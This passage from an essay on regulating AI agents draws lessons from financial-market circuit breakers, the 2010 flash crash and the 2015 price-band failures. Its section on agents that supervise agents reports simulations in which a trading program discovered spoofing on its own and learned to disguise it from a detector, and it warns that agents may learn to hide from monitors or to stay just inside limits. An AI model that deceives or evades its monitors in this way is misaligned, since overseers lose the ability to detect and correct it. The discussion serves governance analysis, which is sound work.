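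Reid and colleagues lend this view some support, because many of their controls extend what organisations already do with people, such as limiting each worker's authority, keeping audit trails and preventing anyone from approving a payment they requested.

A neutral law can still rest on assumptions about people. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, yet the German petrol programs may have raised margins without any agreement. Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit can restrain an employee but not an agent, so the law has to work through the agent's owner and fails if nobody can find the owner. Courts also act after the harm and at human speed, so a judgment on the frozen medicine might clarify the law for everyone but could not have stopped the van.

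General duties therefore work better for deciding who must answer for an agent than for stopping it in time. The technical details could go in standards that experts revise every few months, as IMDA does with its guidance. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) goes further for finance and proposes replaceable oversight software that regulators and firms would update as fast as the models change. Either approach needs a law that makes the standards compulsory. Srinivasan complains that developers are already building tools to identify agents and trace their actions, but have no legal duty to use them.

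## Historical evidence on advance rules and crisis response

Financial markets have the longest record of rules for programs that interact faster than people can follow. Most trading programs are much simpler than today's AI agents, but they also react to other firms' programs, and exchanges have often had to stop them automatically. This record lets us check the arguments for writing rules early and for waiting.

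### The crash of May 6, 2010

The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, and adds its own analysis of the trading records. Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, gave the Senate the figures for shares in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010).

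| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reaches its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close |
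| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing contracts among themselves, and every resale added to the volume. Volume could therefore rise without more people wanting to buy, which made the rule risky. If one contract changed hands twelve times, the program would sell slightly more than one extra contract, so its own sales could lead it to sell more.

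In the 14 seconds before the pause, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200. By then, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders had not started the crash. Their programs managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the previous three days, although this ordinary trading made the fall worse. The mutual fund's program accounted for about 42% of the net sales by traders who were reducing their holdings that day, and there were other large sellers. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, that "there was no one culprit".

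The fall in E-minis spread to shares because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Some firms that normally bought shares withdrew, and falling prices set off customers' automatic orders to sell. Procter & Gamble's shares fell about 36%, and one stock that had opened above $40 traded for a cent.

Prices stabilised as soon as E-mini trading resumed. A single event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but prices rose even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

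### Why the older halts did not trigger

American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, adopted in 1988 after shares fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. By 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow would stop all trading for an hour if it happened before 2 p.m. The Dow was down 9.16% at its low, but even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because after 2:30 p.m. the rules required a fall of 20%.

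Regulators had made the halts less sensitive in 1998, letting shares fall further before trading stopped and making afternoon halts harder to trigger, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The halts had operated only once before, in 1997, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012).

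The halts also depended on an average of 30 companies' stock prices, so one stock's fall to a cent could not trigger them. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single stock, but other exchanges could keep trading it at lower prices. This had become more important because the New York exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks had dropped from 79% in 2005 to 25% in 2009. When Schapiro testified, people still disagreed about whether the slowdown had attracted buyers or driven orders elsewhere.

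### Price bands and August 24, 2015

The exchanges proposed a remedy within two weeks, and the SEC approved it in June 2010. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved more than 10% in five minutes, every exchange would stop trading it for five minutes.

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes a flaw in this rule. The pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could stop trading in a share that had no real problem. From April 2013, exchanges began replacing the pauses with price bands, which block such trades. If a share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes and its band is 5%, nobody may trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands are twice as wide at the start and end of the day.

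Regulators also lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and let it trigger a halt until 3:25 p.m. Under those rules, the exchanges would probably have halted the whole market on May 6 before it reached its low.

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) describes August 24, 2015 as the first true test of these reforms. The paper was written for BlackRock, which sells some of the funds affected. Bad news from Asia had frightened investors overnight. In the first 15 minutes of trading that day, more than a fifth of the S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*.

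The bands set off 1,278 pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them involved just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the basket, which pulls the prices together. That morning, nearly half the underlying shares had not started trading on the New York exchange, so traders could not tell what many funds were worth. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all its shares had opened on time.

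The bands could also be set around the wrong price. Exchanges centred the first band of the day on the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and sell, as the fund company Global X explains. Suppose a fund is worth $98, but the best buyer offers $50 and the best seller asks $100. The midpoint is $75, and a 10% band runs from $67.50 to $82.50, so nobody may trade the fund at $98. If trading resumes at the top of the band after each pause, the upper limit rises to $90.75 and then to $99.83, so the price needs two pauses to get back to $98.

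Exchanges also lacked a common procedure for restarting trading, which ICI, the fund industry's association, thought may have added to the volatility. The first repair took eight months. An amendment approved in April 2016 centred the first band on the previous day's closing price. If the fund in the example had closed at $100 the day before, its first band would have run from $90 to $110, which includes its real value. The second repair took 17 months. An amendment approved in January 2017 extended each pause until the share's main exchange had reopened trading, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017).

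In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days. Markets "halted as intended" each time, according to the exchange operator MIAX (2022). Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports a World Federation of Exchanges finding that share returns on average stabilised afterwards. However, the federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, and returns might have stabilised anyway.

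The 2020 halts used thresholds written after the 2010 crash, in a system created after the 1987 crash. Each reform responded to one crisis and was already in place when the next one came.

### The case for writing rules early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that rule makers can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet see what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues warn in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that the full risks of AI may likewise become a political priority only after society relies on it too much to change course.

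Collingridge's dilemma alone doesn't support early rules, because part of the dilemma is that early rule-makers know little. The case for acting early needs further premises, three of which can be checked against evidence from the markets.

**Interactions happen faster than people can respond.** In the 14 seconds before the E-mini pause, no supervisor could have seen what was happening, understood it and stopped the market. The exchange could stop it only because it already had software to do so. But the mutual fund's program ran for 19 minutes, long enough for a person to switch it off. Speed is therefore a reason to automate the emergency stop, but human supervision is still useful.

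**Harm may be irreversible.** This premise is weaker in markets than elsewhere. Prices recovered within the hour, and exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities, but only trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. A customer who sold a $40 share at $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17 did not. The cancellations also took bargains away from buyers who had taken a risk while others were selling. AI agents can do things that no exchange could cancel, such as freezing a delivery of medicine or publishing a secret.

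**Nobody can assign blame afterwards without records.** The crash strongly supports this. Schapiro told the Senate that record-keeping rules differed between share markets, and that identifying large traders from the existing data often took weeks or longer. The official report came out almost five months after the crash. In the futures market, by contrast, a single set of records showed the account behind every trade and the time of the trade to the second. Kirilenko and colleagues used these records to show that high-frequency traders had not started the fall. The SEC was already preparing a proposal for a single audit trail covering all share markets.

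The premise about records is the most useful for AI agents because a duty to keep records, unlike a specific limit on their behaviour, doesn't require anyone to predict how the agents will fail.

### The case for waiting

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against too much precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (preventing predicted dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them). Anticipation works well when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. When they can't, they spend money and effort on the wrong precautions and have less left for recovering from the failure that occurs. On this view, a detailed code for AI agents would be a poor use of money and effort while nobody knows what their most common failures will be.

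Market rule-makers have often misjudged the hazard. The 1988 halts were designed for a broad decline and did not help when single shares collapsed in minutes. The price bands could exclude the right price. But all of these rules were adopted after a crisis, so waiting did not prevent the mistake, and people who wait for a failure may prepare only for the same failure to happen again.

Opponents of early rules also warn that such rules may bind the wrong parties. After the 2010 crash, more than 80% of the American retail advisers in one survey mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", and some people wanted to ban high-frequency trading. A ban would have removed traders who made the fall worse, but it would not have stopped a mutual fund company from using the same selling program. In this case, the risk of binding the wrong parties came from reacting quickly,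 before anyone had studied the records.

The best example of false assurance is a rule that required some professional traders to offer both a buying and a selling price for a share at all times, so that customers could always trade. The rule did not require a reasonable price, so traders who did not want to buy could comply by offering a cent, which they expected nobody to accept. On May 6, automatic sell orders accepted those offers.

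Wildavsky's claim that people learn from failures also fits the record, since each repair to the halts fixed a fault that a bad day had exposed. But the SEC was already examining some of the 2010 problems before the crash. In January of that year, it had asked the public whether fast traders would supply or withdraw buying interest under stress, and had proposed stricter risk controls for brokers, but neither effort had led to a rule by May. Schapiro said that the crash added "greater urgency" to this work. A crisis may therefore matter as much for motivating regulators to act as for what it teaches them.

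Learning also depends on access to the evidence. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the CFTC cut off academic access to the trading data after they published their first results, so they could not estimate how much fast traders raise other traders' costs. AI companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally, so even fewer people may learn from early incidents among agents.

### Adaptive governance

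Adaptive governance is a position between these two. Its supporters expect the first rules to be partly wrong, so they plan from the start how to correct them. They propose automatic limits to contain failures, reports to explain them, and fixed dates for revising the rules. Collingridge similarly advised people who can't predict a technology's effects to favour choices they can easily reverse.

LaForge and colleagues propose this approach for AI. They suggest a neutral scientific observatory that would keep a database of incidents and identify thresholds beyond which risk becomes unacceptable. They also warn that too strong a correction can overshoot. A badly placed price band, for example, can hold back a recovery.

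American exchanges came close to this model by introducing their halts as pilots with an expiry date. But scheduled revision can turn into routine renewal. The exchanges kept extending the pilot for market-wide halts, with expiry dates in October 2019, October 2020, October 2021, March 2022 and April 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). In September 2020, six months after the halts had operated, the SEC asked for a study of how they had performed. The exchanges and their advisers delivered it in March 2021, and the SEC made the halts permanent a year later, in an order titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

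The exchanges could take this long because the halts were already in force during the review. A slow review would matter more if the rule were wrong, or if AI agents changed greatly before the review ended. A revision date is also of little use unless someone has to present evidence by then.

A more basic limit of adaptive governance is that people must survive the first failure to learn from it. A badly placed price band may cost some investors money, but the market opens again the next day. When a single failure could do permanent damage, as with agents that control weapons or dangerous materials, waiting for evidence before setting limits is a poor plan, even if the early limits turn out to be badly designed.

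### Agents that supervise agents

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd argue that periodic reviews by people are too slow for AI in finance, and propose giving much of the supervision to software, including AI agents. Their design has four layers:

- **Beside each model:** a module checks what the model is doing and can restrict or isolate it within milliseconds.
- **Within each firm:** software combines these reports and looks for failures that affect several models at once.
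- **At the regulator:** agents examine anonymised data from many firms for collusion or instability that no single firm could see.
- **With independent auditors:** separate software checks the firms' systems.

A firm could change one rule, such as a limit on daily losses, by replacing one module instead of every trading model. The design also combines simple fixed rules with agents that act more independently, and uses products from different suppliers, so that one fault or attack is less likely to disable everything.

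Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to carry them out. In earlier simulations they cite, a trading program given only the goal of making a profit discovered spoofing by itself. Another learned to disguise it as normal trading. When researchers trained that second program against a spoofing detector, it eventually avoided detection by trading honestly.

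These results show that some parts of the design can work in a simulation, but nobody has tested the four layers together. Training against a detector worked here, but it risks teaching a program to hide from its monitor, as Reid and colleagues warn. The supervising agents would themselves form a multi-agent system, and if many of them ran on similar models, they could all halt trading at once.

### How far the comparison holds

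An exchange can stop trading because every order for its products passes through its own computers. Its customers are registered or trade through registered brokers. A regulator can also require all exchanges to pause together, and price is a common warning signal that software can check many times a second.

AI agents on a large online marketplace work under fairly similar conditions. The marketplace can identify its users, suspend them and watch for sudden changes in prices or orders. One useful lesson it can take from market history is to test how trade will restart as carefully as how it will stop.

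Nobody can pause all the agents that meet on the open web, as an exchange can pause trading, and no single number shows that something is going wrong. Even in 2010, when only a handful of regulated exchanges dealt in the same shares, if one slowed trading the others did not have to follow. Cloud companies and the firms that supply models might play part of an exchange's role, since many agents depend on them. But a supplier sees only its own customers, and it could shut down thousands of harmless agents to stop a few harmful ones.

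The market record is also weak evidence of how more capable agents would behave. The mutual fund's program ignored prices, and a more capable one would probably have slowed down as they collapsed. More capable programs might also learn where the limits are and stay just inside them, much as the simulated spoofing program tried to evade its detector.

Stopping is also less safe outside markets. When an exchange pauses, its customers keep what they own and lose only the chance to trade for a while. An agent cooling a van full of medicine can't stop without spoiling the load. Before anyone could order such agents to pause, their developers would have to decide what each one should do when it receives the order, such as hold the last safe temperature and call the driver.
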